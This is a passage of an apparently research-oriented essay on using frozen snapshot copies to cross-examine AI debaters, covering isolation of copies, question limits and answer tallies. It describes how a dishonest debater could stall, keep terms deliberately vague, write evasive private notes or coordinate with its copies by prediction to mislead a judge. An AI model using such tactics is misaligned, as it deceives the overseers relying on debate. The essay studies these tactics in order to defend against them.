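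Their simulations are more useful for cross-examination than the five games. There are 27,216 possible numbers, few enough for a program to check after every answer which ones are still possible. A simulated host that ignored its earlier answers had contradicted itself in 79% of games by the fifth turn. One that respected them on 95% of turns still contradicted itself in 12% of games. But a host with no number in mind can avoid contradicting itself by making each answer fit some number that is still possible. The guesser needed 5.92 guesses on average against such a host, the same as against an honest one. A stalling host, which always gave the answer that left the most numbers possible, was just as consistent and made the games 41% longer.

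The stalling host is much like a debater that keeps both readings of "displacement" open. Questioning the live debater further may not expose this, because it can see its earlier answers and stay consistent with them. Frozen copies can't see one another's answers, so they may disagree, and the simulation figures imply how often. After one guess, the median game has 3,864 possible numbers left. If a host without a number draws evenly from these, two copies asked to name the number will agree about once in 3,864 tries. After four guesses the median is down to five numbers, so the copies will agree about once in five tries. By the fifth guess only one number is left, and the copies will agree even though the host never chose one.

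(Real models would agree more often than this, because they tend to pick the same few secrets.)

Another reason to take the copy directly after the disputed statement is that several rounds of later argument can rule out all but one reading of a word. Copies taken after that will all give the remaining reading, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the debater originally meant.

Consistency alone can be misleading for the same reason. In *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025), models had to pick a secret noun from a list of 80 to 100 and answer up to twenty yes-or-no questions about it. A model lost only if an answer contradicted its earlier ones, so it could score 100% without ever having picked a word. Gemini 2.0 Pro stayed consistent in 95.5% of games, and the cheaper Flash and Flash-Lite versions in 91.2% and 82.5%. These models are old, and newer ones may well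 do better.

Baldelli and colleagues designed a test that comes closer to using frozen copies. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), they prove that an agent whose only memory is the public conversation can't hold a fixed secret that the conversation doesn't already determine. To test whether an agent holds such a secret, they stop a game while several words are still possible and fork the dialogue. They then ask the agent to reveal its secret and check whether it affirms that word and rejects the alternatives. Ordinary chat models failed, as Kocakir and Ugurdag report, and so did models with a memory that retrieves facts from earlier conversations.

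When someone asks a model to think of a secret number, nothing in the request favours 48,213 over 48,231, so the choice is arbitrary and leaves no record. The meaning of a word in an argument is different, because the surrounding text usually favours one reading. A copy with the same text and weights also computes the same internal state that the debater had at that point, apart from small rounding differences, so copies can give the same meaning for a word even if nobody wrote that meaning down.

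The hidden-number results apply most directly to a sentence that supports two readings about equally well. A dishonest debater has reason to use such sentences, and if its copies disagree about one, they reveal the ambiguity the examiner was looking for. But copies of an honest debater that used a word loosely will disagree in the same way.

### Writing the definitions down first

One remedy is to have each debater write private definitions before every statement. Before writing A2 in the iceberg debate, A would have to note whether "displacement" includes the air. The program would save the note in the snapshot and leave it in the live debater's context, but hide it from the opponent and the judge. An honest debater's copies should then agree, because they all read the same definition. The notes in the 2020 game for two teams had a similar purpose, but the opponent could read them too.

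The Hangman study gives some idea of how well this might work. With an explicit private memory, agents passed the consistency test in up to 100% of Hangman games, but one model passed in only 16–20% of medical diagnosis games, where the agent has to answer yes-or-no questions about the case. The definition of one word is more like the Hangman secret, while a debater's whole position, from which a copy has to derive answers to questions nobody anticipated, is probably closer to the diagnosis. Keeping all the private reasoning also restored consistency, but it took about ten times as much context as an explicit memory, which is a reason to prefer short definitions.

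Notes won't stop a debater from staying vague on purpose. A commenter on the 2020 writeup imagined a player in a word-guessing game whose notes say that there is no word and that the partner should pretend there is one. A debater could likewise write "keep this term open and avoid committing to a reading" instead of a definition, and its copies would follow the instruction. The examiner could still show the judge that the copies were evasive, but would be no better off than without notes.

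It would help to let the examiner open a note if the debater's later argument seems to conflict with it. An instruction to leave the term undefined would look very bad to the judge, so the debater has a reason to write a real definition. Kocakir and Ugurdag use the same principle in their fix for Bulls-and-Cows. A server, not the model, draws the number and stores it where nothing can overwrite it. The server also publishes a fingerprint of the number combined with random data, so that nobody can find the number by trying all 27,216 possibilities. At the end, the server reveals the number and the random data, and the player checks them against the fingerprint.

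A debate can use the same locked slot and final reveal. The fingerprint matters only if someone distrusts whoever runs the debate, so a research team questioning its own models can just store the note. The scoring doesn't carry over, because code can compare each Bulls-and-Cows guess with the number, but someone has to judge whether A3 uses "displacement" as the note defined it.

Notes on a single statement take much less work than the full list of claims that Barnes considered and gave up, but they will also be incomplete, because a debater will only define the words it identifies as ambiguous. In the iceberg debate, it might define "displacement" but not "weight". The examiner still needs the copies for the words that the notes leave out.

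### Sharing activations between the debaters

Notes make the copies more consistent, but the examiner still has to choose which question to ask, and for that it has to predict its opponent's answers. A commenter on the writeup therefore suggested that the debaters share activations (the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text) as well as weights. The debaters would be like two heads, or output stages, on one model. Barnes described them the same way to Filan in 2021, as two copies of one model "also sharing activations", so that one should know what the other is planning to answer.

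Activations depend on all the preceding text, so two runs of the same model have the same activations only until their contexts first differ. If the system prompt assigns each debater's side, A's and B's activations differ almost from the beginning. The program could put the shared debate first and the assigned sides last, which would give both debaters the same activations up to that point. But those activations are computed from text that both can read anyway, and they contain nothing about what A privately intends.

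To learn A's intentions, B would need access to A's private reasoning or to its activations while it is writing. An ordinary text interface doesn't provide activations, so sharing them requires control of the machines that run the model, modified software, and probably training B to use them. If the sharing went both ways, A would also learn which step B planned to attack. The frozen copies would have to be excluded from the sharing, because activations from the live debate would give them information from after the snapshot.

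A substitute that uses fewer resources is to ask several copies the same question and see how often each answer comes up, but this doesn't help find the right question to ask.

### When a debater has honestly changed its mind

Cutting the context early can make an honest debater look dishonest, because language models, unlike the honest side in the theory, change their answers when given a good argument. Suppose A sincerely believes in A2 that the total displacement rises, B convinces it otherwise in B2, and A admits this in A3. B can still produce a copy from directly after A2 that contradicts A3. A judge who assumes that one debater never misleads anyone may take this as proof that A lied.

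The objection is weak for questions about meaning, because B2 can change A's view of whether the displacement rises but not which volume A meant when it wrote A2. The objection is fair for questions about facts, especially if A has since found a document that the copy lacks. The examiner should therefore mainly ask copies what a statement meant. If it asks about facts, the judge should know what evidence the copy didn't have.

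Debaters also need a way to change position openly. The 2020 rules already allow a debater to concede an objection, which then becomes part of that debater's own argument. This rule could be extended so that a copy's answer counts against a debater only if it contradicts something the debater still maintains. A dishonest debater could then withdraw any claim it can't defend, but it would lose the claim each time. If A gives up "ice and air" for "only the ice", it also gives up the step from increased displacement to spilled water. A then has to write a new argument, and B can also question a copy taken directly after that argument.

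If A changes position without saying so, the examiner can ask copies taken at several points in the debate the same question and find where the answer changes. A change that follows a new document looks less suspicious than one that follows an attack, although a good attack is also a legitimate reason to change position.

Honest debaters can avoid some of these contradictions by not overstating their confidence. Barnes told Filan that the team switched from asking judges whether claims were true or false to having them compare two answers. This let a debater with only fuzzy knowledge say that something was probably the case, and win if it could show that a more confident answer was overconfident. If the copy says "probably", the debater has room to correct the claim later. But a dishonest debater can say "probably" about everything, so the judge has to decide when the hedging is evasive.

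## Keeping later parts of the debate away from the copy

A frozen copy's answers must not depend on anything said after the snapshot. In *Debate update*, a follow-up from December 2020, Barnes and Christiano specify that the copy must not know which branch of the argument the debate went into.

Leaving the later messages out of the copy's context keeps most of the later debate away from it. But the software around the model may still hold later material, and the examiner's question may reveal some, because the examiner writes it after reading the whole debate.

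### The branching procedure

The program saves a record each time a debater finishes a statement, and opens a new branch from that record for each copy.

```
save(debater):                      # run directly after each statement
    record = exact text of the debater's context
             + model version and sampling settings
             + read-only copy of its files and tool results
    id = SHA-256(record)
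    store record under id           # never edit it afterwards
    return id

ask(id, question, n):               # n = number of copies
    repeat n times:
        branch = full copy of the record stored under id
        if SHA-256(branch) differs from id: stop, report a fault
        start a new process: no memory, no network
        restore the files and tool results from branch
        choose a new random seed
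        add the question to the context, and nothing else
        answer = model output, at most 200 characters
        log id, question, seed and answer
        delete the branch and its process
    return the answers to the examiner only
```

SHA-256 computes a short fingerprint of the record that changes if any character does. Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari (2025), in *Context Branching for LLM Conversations*, use the same method in ContextBranch, a 900-line Python tool for programmers who want to explore an idea without cluttering their main conversation. They prove that nothing done in one branch changes the messages in another. The proof covers only the messages their software stores, not data that a provider or tool may retain. ContextBranch can also inject messages from one branch into another, directly after the shared history, but a debate program should leave that operation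 out.

Files and tools need the same care as text. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents recover from errors, restores the whole environment before each attempt. It compares tool outputs, database values and fingerprints with the recorded ones, and the model acts only if they match. It also separately reports runs in which the serving software rejected the restored history. A debate program should report such failures separately too, so that the examiner can't present a copy's failure to start as evasion.

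Ten copies with the same random seed may give the same answer ten times. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) notes in its instructions for resuming a model from saved text that reproducing a sampled output also requires the sampler's random state. Logging the seed lets a team that runs its own model repeat a disputed answer.

For a follow-up question, the program saves the branch as a new record before deleting it.

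| | Examiner | Live opponent | Copy being questioned | Other copies | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main thread up to the snapshot | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Opponent's private notes up to the snapshot | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Main thread after the snapshot | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| The question | yes | if quoted | yes | no | if quoted |
| The answers | all | if quoted | its own | no | if quoted |

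### Leaks in the software

Six leaks come from how the program builds and runs the copy:

- Instructions can reveal the time. A line such as "Round 4 of 6: your opponent has a question" tells a copy from round 2 that the debate went on for two more rounds and that its statement is still in dispute. The program should leave out round numbers, clock times and remaining budgets. Being questioned at all is also a hint, unless the program puts a routine question to a copy after every statement.
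- A provider may store facts from one conversation and add them to another. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, put the entire context into each request and turned off server-side memory, retrieval and prompt rewriting. If a service doesn't allow this, an implementer can't be sure that the copy is isolated.
- Restoring the conversation may leave later files in place. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a user can rewind the conversation, the code or both, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A branch in the same process also keeps permissions granted during the session, while a fork in a new process does not. The program should restore the files together with the text and always start a new process.
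- Software may summarise old messages late in the debate, when it is already clear which word matters. A summary that reads "A argued that the displacement (of the ice) rises" has settled the dispute. The copy needs the text exactly as it stood at the snapshot. Memory tools carry the same risk. *Traverse* (2026) describes one for web-search agents that returns the most recent saved summary and, on request, part of the conversation behind it. A copy that received the current identifier could read the later debate.
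- A copy that answers several questions can infer the examiner's plan from their order, and will also try to match its earlier answers. Each new question should go to a new copy, except for deliberate follow-ups.
- Answers can return to the live debater. If it sees that its copies disagreed, it can prepare an explanation before the examiner uses the answers. The program should hold them back until the examiner quotes one. From then on the live debater has that answer in its context, and so does every later snapshot, so agreement between those later copies and the quoted answer means little.

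*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) shows how much seeing its earlier answer can discourage a model from changing it. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city, then to make a final choice with its first answer either visible or masked. In some cases they added advice from a fictitious second model. Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see the first one and in 32.5% when it couldn't. With its answer visible and no advice, it never changed. If a copy can see its earlier answers, an examiner who asks it the same question ten times may therefore get ten matching answers even though the debater never settled on a meaning.

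### Questions that reveal the attack

Once these leaks are closed, a copy's answer depends only on the snapshot and the question, so the copy can learn about the later debate only from the question. If the examiner must choose from k fixed questions, the choice can reveal at most log₂ k bits. For example, four question forms combined with eight terms give 32 questions, and so at most 5 bits. Free text of 200 characters can reveal far more. But the dishonest debater in the iceberg example needs only one bit to learn whether step 1 or step 2 is under attack, so a short menu is not enough by itself. The question also has to be one that the examiner would ask whichever step was under attack.

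"Does 'displacement' cover the ice and the air, or only the ice?" meets this condition. "Doesn't the extra ice just fill the space the bubble left?" does not, because it reveals an attack on step 2, which lets the copy answer that it meant the ice and the air. The wording can also pressure the copy. Kumaran and colleagues found that models gave opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice, compared with what probability theory recommends, so a question that opens with "your opponent has shown that" may lead even an honest copy to change its answer.

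The simplest protection is for the examiner to question the copy before choosing an objection, as the honest debater does in the prime-counting example, so that the question can't reveal the choice. A program could go further by asking separate copies to define every important term right after each statement, then withholding the answers until the examiner asks for them. Most of these answers would go unused, and someone would still have to identify the important terms in advance.

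Decoy questions are a compromise that requires fewer resources. Suppose a statement has ten terms, each equally likely to be in dispute. If examiners ask only about the disputed term, the copy can infer which one it is from the question. If half of all questions instead concern a term chosen at random, the copy can infer only a 55% chance that the term it is asked about is in dispute.

The difficult case is a question that seems to need a later claim to make sense. Suppose B argues in B2 that water fills the hole left by the bubble, and wants to know whether A had allowed for this in A2. A copy from directly after A2 has never seen B's claim. There are several ways to ask:

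1. B can move the comparison out of the question. It asks the copy "After the air escapes, what occupies the space where the bubble was?" and sets the answer beside the later claim in the main thread. This also works when B wants to show that A2 and A3 conflict, because the copy can explain A2 without hearing about A3.
2. A separate model can rewrite the question neutrally. It should receive only B's question and the public text up to the snapshot, so that it can't add anything from the later debate. It would remove phrases like "given that" and "do you still think". It may also blunt the question, so B should be able to reject the new wording.
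3. The rules can restrict B to fixed forms, such as "Does [phrase] include [thing]?" or "Is it true that [claim]?" B could still put its own argument into the second form. To hide which side B takes, the program can ask one copy whether water fills the hole and another whether the hole stays empty.
4. If none of these works, B can include the later claim and have the program label the exchange, so that nobody mistakes it for an isolated answer.

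The first option should be tried first because it reveals the least to the copy and needs no extra model. All four options are supported by argument rather than experiment. Nobody has measured how often a neutral rewrite changes what a debater wanted to ask, or how many useful questions the fixed forms exclude.

### How much the history changes an answer

These precautions matter because later text can change a model's answers. The most direct evidence comes from *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They asked a model about a moral dilemma or a safety-related request, had it debate a model from another family for ten rounds, and then asked the same question again. GPT-5's stated position shifted 54.7% of the time, DeepSeek V3.1's 44.4%, Claude 4 Sonnet's 24.9% and GPT-OSS-120B's 24.4%. In related runs where only one model tried to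 persuade the other, positions shifted early, so leaking even a round or two to the copy could change its answers.

A copy saved before those debates would have had none of that argument in its context. But the models in the study changed their opinions, not what they meant by their words, and nobody rewarded them for winning. The results therefore show that a debate can change a model's later answers, but not that models reinterpret their own earlier statements to escape an attack.

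Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, used a procedure much closer to cross-examination. They started with factual questions that a model answered correctly under two different wordings. They pushed the model toward a false answer for up to four turns, saved the exact conversation when the model first accepted it, and started independent branches from that point. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, recovered the right answer in 16 of 46 cases with the full history. When they replaced that history with the original question and a neutral acknowledgement, it did so in 42.

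The other models Dutta and colleagues tested this way, from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, showed no reliable difference. Across the six larger models they reached through outside providers, starting afresh didn't help overall (79 of 87 correct with the history and 75 without). The effect of removing later text can vary from large to almost none depending on the model, so a team has to test the model it plans to use. The study also didn't give any model a side to defend, and in a debate, a model that can recover the truth when asked might still have reason not to.

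Two more studies removed the model's own replies. Şenol gave three models 48 arithmetic problems in pieces, over four to nine turns. Each model saw either the full dialogue or only the user's messages, called a fresh prefix. With the fresh prefix, the number of problems solved rose from 33 to 43 for GPT-4o-mini and from 3 to 17 for Mistral-7B. Llama-4 Scout went from 41 to 46, which could be chance. Both conditions contained all the facts, but the fresh prefix was also shorter, so Şenol doesn't attribute the whole effect to what the replies said.

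Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations instead in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* A second model flagged 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3%) for carrying over a mistake or assumption from an earlier reply. Huang and colleagues then regenerated the 96 flagged replies in the three most common categories, after replacing the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. The carry-over disappeared every time. The replacement left little to carry over, so the test mainly rules out the length of the earlier text as the cause.

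Neither study isolates a model from later text the way a frozen copy requires, because the copy must keep its own statements up to the snapshot. Their results are more relevant to the live debater. Once it has written "only the ice" in A3, it may repeat that reading because the words are in its context, without planning to deceive anyone. A difference between the copy and the live debater therefore shows that the answer changed, but not why. In one of the regenerated replies, GPT-5.2 apologised for the filler text as if it had written it, which is a good reason to reword the examiner's question and never the copy's own history.

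The ContextBranch experiment found only a small benefit from branching. In 30 programming scenarios, GPT-4 answered a final question either with three irrelevant digressions in its context or without them, and another GPT-4 session scored the answers. Removing the digressions cut the context from 31 messages to 13 and raised the average score from 8.46 to 8.67 out of 10. Accuracy rose only from 9.03 to 9.07. An opponent's attack is relevant to the debate, unlike these digressions, so the result is weak evidence of how much branching would help there.

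In *MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the closest counterpart to a frozen copy is a checker that doesn't see the answer it checks. One model plays three roles: a solver answers a question from a set of documents, a proposer turns the claims in that answer into short questions, and the checker answers those questions from the documents alone. Training penalises the solver and the checker if any of their answers differ. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average score on two tests of whether answers stay faithful to their sources rose from 55.2% to about 75%.

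That gain is measured against the untrained model, so it combines the effects of blinding and training. The blinding is also incomplete, because the proposer writes its questions from the hidden answer. For example, "How far did sales fall in 2023?" would reveal to the checker that the solver said sales fell. An examiner's questions could reveal later parts of the debate to a frozen copy in the same way. Unlike a frozen copy, the checker has no earlier statement of its own to explain, so *MARCH* is better evidence for blind checking of facts against documents than for asking a debater what it meant.

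### Testing the isolation

A team can check its own software by adding a different random string to each later message, file, summary and tool result, then searching for those strings in everything the software sends to the copy. It also asks the copy to repeat any of the strings it can find, which may catch material that the provider added. A summary would probably drop a random string, so the team should also plant a harmless fact, for example that the tub is green, and ask the copy for the colour. It should also put a marker in a copy's context to confirm that the model reports markers when it has them. The team should run these tests in practice debates so that the odd strings don't distract debaters in real ones.

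A second test checks whether later parts of the debate affect the copy's answers. From one snapshot taken after A2, the team runs one debate in which B attacks step 1 and another in which B attacks step 2. It then puts the same question to copies in both debates and compares how often they answer "only the ice". With 100 copies in each debate, a gap of up to about 14 percentage points could be chance. A larger gap suggests a leak in the software. Repeating the test with questions that B writes itself measures how much the later debate affects the copies' answers through the wording of the questions. Putting the question to the live debaters as well shows how much their answers change when they have seen the later debate.

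The rest of the request has to stay identical. Dutta and colleagues reran some of their comparisons after finding that their random seeds had differed between stages. They also found that Llama 3.2 3B recovered in only 23 of 46 cases when they removed all the pressure but kept the original question and its correct answer, so even history that seems harmless can change the result.

For the third test, the team gives spare copies the examiner's question and has them guess which step B attacked. The baseline should be the accuracy of copies that guess without the question, rather than chance, because A2 alone may reveal which step is weaker. If accuracy is 70% without the question and 72% with it, the question reveals little, but a rise to 95% would be a reason to reword it. A weak guesser will miss some leaks, so the team should also run the test with a stronger model.

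### Coordination by prediction

A copy can anticipate the debate even when it is perfectly isolated. It has the same weights as the live debater, argues the same side, and has read the same text up to the snapshot. In the iceberg debate, it might work out that B understands buoyancy and will probably attack step 1, and so answer "only the ice" because that reading protects the step. The live debater can later reconstruct this reasoning and keep to the same reading, so the two coordinate without exchanging any text.

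This does little harm if B questions the copy before objecting. B's choice of objection then depends on the copy's answer, so the copy gains nothing by predicting better.

The danger is greater once B has committed to an objection. Under the 2020 rules, the next round covers only that objection, so a copy that predicted it correctly can give the reading that protects the step, and B can't go back to the other objection. If each of ten copies predicts independently and is right 80% of the time, there is an 89% chance that at least one gives the other reading, in which case B can show the judge the conflict. If the copies all reason alike, asking ten helps B no more than asking one.

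Barnes and colleagues compare the situation to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other. Teammates must play the same move or lose, but they cannot secretly agree on one. Any reasoning that leads a player to its teammate's move also leads the opponents to the same move. Barnes and colleagues believe that their version of debate has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that each side would keep after learning the other's.

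Private notes would let the copies secretly agree on answers, because a debater could write down how to respond to each likely attack. This is another reason to let the examiner open the notes when there is a dispute.

Coordination is hardest to detect when the copy and the live debater agree on something false. *MARCH* also rewards two roles of one model for agreeing, but its checker has documents to answer from. An examiner asking about facts can request a source or a calculation that the judge can check. The examiner has no such outside record for the meaning of a word, so it has to take the agreed reading and show which step of the argument that reading makes false.

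## How many questions to allow and how long answers may be

Even a perfectly isolated copy can produce misleading evidence. An examiner who asks enough questions will eventually get an odd answer from an honest copy, and a copy that can answer at any length can mention both meanings of an ambiguous word without committing to either. Limiting the number of questions and the length of answers reduces these problems, but limits that are too tight mostly hurt the honest side.

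### What each limit is for

Besides saving computation, a cap on the number of questions is mainly meant to limit how many chances the examiner has to find a slip. It saves the judge little time, because the judge reads only the exchanges that a debater quotes. If the cap is too low, a dishonest debater can use more ambiguous terms than the examiner can ask about.

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) gives a rough idea of how many questions a model asks when the number isn't capped. One model, the examiner, questioned another about a single factual claim, such as "The Greek god of marriage is Hera", and then decided whether the claim was true. Examiners asked six or seven questions on average. They were allowed up to five turns but usually stopped after one or two rounds of follow-ups. These were early models checking simple facts, and an argument about icebergs would probably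 need more questions.

A limit on question length stops the examiner from packing its own argument into the question, or from asking three things at once and letting the copy answer the easiest. The 2020 limit of 200 characters is long enough for the question Barnes and colleagues wrote to settle what "displacement" covers, which takes about 130. A short question can still put pressure on a copy. *Who Flips?* (2026) challenged seven frontier models with counter-arguments and found that the effect of an argument's length depended on the model, so a question's wording needs checking too.

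A tight limit on answer length forces the copy to choose one meaning for an ambiguous term. With 200 characters, a copy asked about "displacement" has room for one reading and a brief explanation. With 1,000, it can explain that displacement is a volume of water, that the ice matters most and that the air also contributes. The live debater can later quote whichever part supports its argument, and the examiner has to question another copy about what the answer meant.

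But an answer can also be too short. An honest debater might mean everything below the waterline, which is ice and air before the air escapes and only ice afterwards. That qualification fits into 100 characters but not into one word, and either "both" or "ice" would misstate the debater's position. The program shouldn't cut an answer off at the limit either, because that may remove a qualification. It should tell the copy the limit and ask it to shorten any answer that is too long. The limit should apply only to the visible answer, so that the copy can still reason privately first.

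### Picking one answer out of ten

Suppose an honest copy gives a stray answer with probability p, perhaps because it misreads the question. If the examiner asks k copies, the chance of at least one stray answer is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 5% and k = 10, that is about 40%. Under the 2020 rules, the examiner can then show the judge the stray answer and leave out the other nine.

| Stray answers from an honest copy | 1 try | 3 tries | 10 tries | 50 tries |
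|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 89% | over 99% |

Just five questions, each put to ten copies, give an opponent fifty tries, so limiting repeats doesn't protect an honest debater unless the number of questions is also limited.

The true rate may well be above 5%. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put questions about moral responsibility to 19 model configurations, ten times each. The median share of tries that gave a model's most common answer ranged from 63% to 84% across questions. The answers were points on a scale, so many of the other answers may have been only one step from the most common one. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) reports that models change their answer at least once on a large portion of the questions in GPQA, a difficult science test.

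The rate also depends on the question. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) had DeepSeek answer 44 questions about one paper in eight fresh runs. Answers to factual questions, such as the paper's reference, scored 0.92 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, while the overall average was 0.66. An examiner looking for a contradiction can therefore pick the kind of question on which honest copies vary most.

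Turning down the randomness wouldn't fully solve the problem. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites several studies in which repeated requests gave different outputs even under settings that should have made them identical. Turning down the randomness would also hide the variation that shows when a debater has no settled meaning.

### Fixing, counting and charging

One remedy is for the examiner to fix the question and the number of copies before it sees any answers. It then can't stop at the first useful answer, or keep rewording the question until a copy makes a mistake. Fixing every question before the debate starts would go too far, because the examiner doesn't yet know what its opponent will say. The examiner can still hide nine answers out of ten under this rule, so the judge also needs to see all the answers or a tally.

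Showing the judge a tally of all the answers can change which debater a stray answer counts against. For example, an honest debater's copies might stray 5% of the time, while a dishonest debater's copies give the other reading 30% of the time. If the examiner questions ten copies and can show the judge just one answer, it will find a contradiction in 97% of dishonest cases and 40% of honest ones, so a contradiction is 2.4 times as likely to come from the dishonest debater. If the judge sees the full tally and exactly one copy in ten disagreed, that result is 2.6 times as likely to come from the honest debater. If three in ten disagreed, the result is about 25 times as likely to come from the dishonest one.

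This doesn't weaken the theoretical argument for copies, because that argument relies on the answer copies give more than half the time, and a tally shows that answer directly.

Counting free-text answers requires deciding which ones are the same. A reader of the 2020 writeup noted that "dog" and "canine" should count as one answer unless the difference matters to the debate. Existing methods group answers by meaning before counting them, as *Same Feedback, Different Answer* notes, but whoever does the grouping has to decide whether a difference matters. It's easier to have the copies choose from a list.

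The other remedy is to deduct points for each question. Barnes and Christiano proposed something similar in their 2020 update, because a dishonest debater could keep steering the debate back to the same question. Under their "recursion payments", a debater gives up a little of its score to choose where the debate goes next, and the debate ends when neither debater is willing to do so.

Suppose a win is worth 1 point and the examiner loses 0.05 points for each extra copy questioned. If an honest opponent's copies give a stray answer 5% of the time, one more try raises the examiner's chance of winning by at most 0.05, so the expected gain never exceeds the penalty. If the opponent's copies give the other reading 30% of the time, another try is worthwhile if a contradiction would raise the chance of winning by more than about 17 percentage points. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*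 (2023) also used a penalty of 0.05, but it penalized judges for each extra turn of a debate, so it is a precedent for using a penalty but doesn't show that 0.05 is the right size here.

A penalty for each question would fall on an honest examiner whenever its opponent writes an ambiguous term. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes an extreme case, a protocol in which the cross-examiner can accept or dispute each claim. The first dispute ends the debate, and the verifier's ruling on that claim decides the winner. This rule would deter examiners from fishing for slips, but it would also keep them from asking what a word means. If there is a penalty, it should apply only to repeats of a question. With a fixed number of copies and a full tally, a penalty is probably unnecessary.

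### Free text, a list of readings, or yes and no

Free text lets the copy give a reading the examiner hadn't thought of, but it makes answers hardest to count and questions easiest to evade. For questions about meaning, a list of readings works better. In the iceberg debate the options would be "ice and air", "only the ice" and "neither", and a copy that chooses "neither" would have to say what it meant. Without that option, an examiner could leave out the true reading and force an honest copy to choose a false one. The program should shuffle the first two options between copies, since models can favour an answer because of its position.

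Yes-or-no answers are the easiest to count, but the format changes what models answer. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models questions about legal texts, such as whether a clause was "valid" or "void". When the question in English was instead "Is this clause valid?", the number of answers equivalent to "void" rose by 31% to 203%. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found a related problem in newer models. They tested eleven frontier models in about 760,000 controlled replays, and pushback shifted yes-or-no answers toward "no".

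A debater may also answer yes-or-no questions with a stock "yes", as readers of the 2020 writeup warned. One reader replied that the examiner could word its question so that "yes" helps the examiner. Randomly reversing the question is a more general defence. The program would ask half the copies whether "displacement" includes the air and the other half whether it excludes the air. But this limits the examiner to questions that are easy to reverse, and it assumes that honest copies answer both versions consistently.

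Braun's results cast doubt on that assumption. When GPT-4o had two neutral options, it chose the first in 63% of cases. Its answers implied the same choice in only 37% of cases with the yes-or-no version and 43% with "Do you disagree that...?" The last figure doesn't fit Braun's conclusion that the models favour "no" whatever it means. Answering "no" to the "disagree" question implies choosing the first option, so a bias towards "no" would have pushed that figure above 63%. All five models moved away from the first option under both wordings, so averaging the two versions wouldn't recover the neutral answer.

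*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) found a similar weakness: models contradicted themselves when asked how A relates to B and then how B relates to A. For example, they answered "before" more often than "after". A team planning to use random reversal should first check how often honest copies contradict themselves under it.

### One copy for a series, or a new copy each time

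Separate copies show whether the debater had a settled position. A single copy answering a series of questions can clarify a vague answer, but it can also avoid committing to a position. For example, after saying that "displacement" is a volume and that the volume includes the ice, it can still choose either reading. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a guessing game to distinguish this kind of hidden drift in position from open contradiction.

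Questioning separate copies can make an honest debater look inconsistent when one answer depends on another. Suppose a debater knows that exactly one of two measurements is wrong but not which. One copy may answer that the first is wrong, and another that the second is. Barnes and Christiano ran into the same problem with probabilities, and required answers to a debater's later questions to take into account the answers to its earlier ones. An examiner can meet this requirement by asking the same copy both questions, or by including the first answer in the question to a new copy.

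Cohen and colleagues report that follow-ups matter a great deal, but repeating the examination seems to have helped more. On one set of questions, a single examination scored 68.3 for catching false claims without follow-ups and 68.5 with them, while a majority vote over three examinations with follow-ups scored 78.0. Across all their comparisons, single examinations with follow-ups scored between 0.2 and 3.9 points higher than those without.

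The wording of a follow-up also matters. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Flash the same maths questions repeatedly within one conversation. Accuracy varied by 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points when they simply repeated the question, but fell from 40.7% to as low as 30.1% when they said "Think again" instead. Newer models may be steadier, but Huang and Zhang found that the wording of the pushback changed which frontier models gave way most.

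If a copy changes its answer under pressure, that is poor evidence that the debater was lying, because models can also abandon correct answers. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) suggests that models give way mainly when they are wrong, since they changed up to 50% of their initially wrong answers by the fourth turn and about 10% of their correct ones. But the two small models in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) abandoned correct answers for wrong ones 42–43% of the time after a single pushback, and corrected wrong ones only 12–14% of the time. Follow-up questions should be about the missing detail ("Does that include the air?"), not about whether the copy is sure.

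*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) provides better support for comparing answers across contexts. In tests of 16 models on six benchmarks, answers that stayed stable when the context changed were more likely to be correct. But this finding applies to questions of fact, and a debater's copies could agree about what a word meant even if the argument containing it is false.

### Refusals, evasions and obscure questions

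The rules need to distinguish between kinds of non-answer. A copy that rejects both readings and gives a third has committed itself to a meaning, which counts as an answer. "I don't know" is a reasonable reply to a question of fact, but much less reasonable when the question is what the debater meant by a word it has just written. If a copy gives no reading at all, the 2020 remedy is to rephrase the question, then bar the debater from relying on the claim. The rules should also allow the examiner only one free rewording, and let the debater use the claim again once it states a meaning in the main thread.

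Tying the penalty to the claim also protects honest debaters from the obscure questions that worried readers in 2020. If the debater's argument never uses the answer, a refusal or disagreement should carry no penalty. The examiner should therefore have to name the step in the argument that depends on the answer.

For questions of fact, the program can put the same question to copies of the examiner taken at the same point in the debate. If they also refuse to answer, or disagree with one another, the question is probably too hard to count against either side. This check would also identify refusals caused by a model's safety training, for example in a debate about toxic chemicals.

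The rules need a default for exchanges that end without a definite answer. In *LM vs LM*, the examiner reached no clear verdict in 9–15% of cases, which Cohen and colleagues counted as rejections of the claim. In a debate, that default would give the examiner a reason to create confusion, so an inconclusive exchange should count for neither side.

### What policy debate can teach

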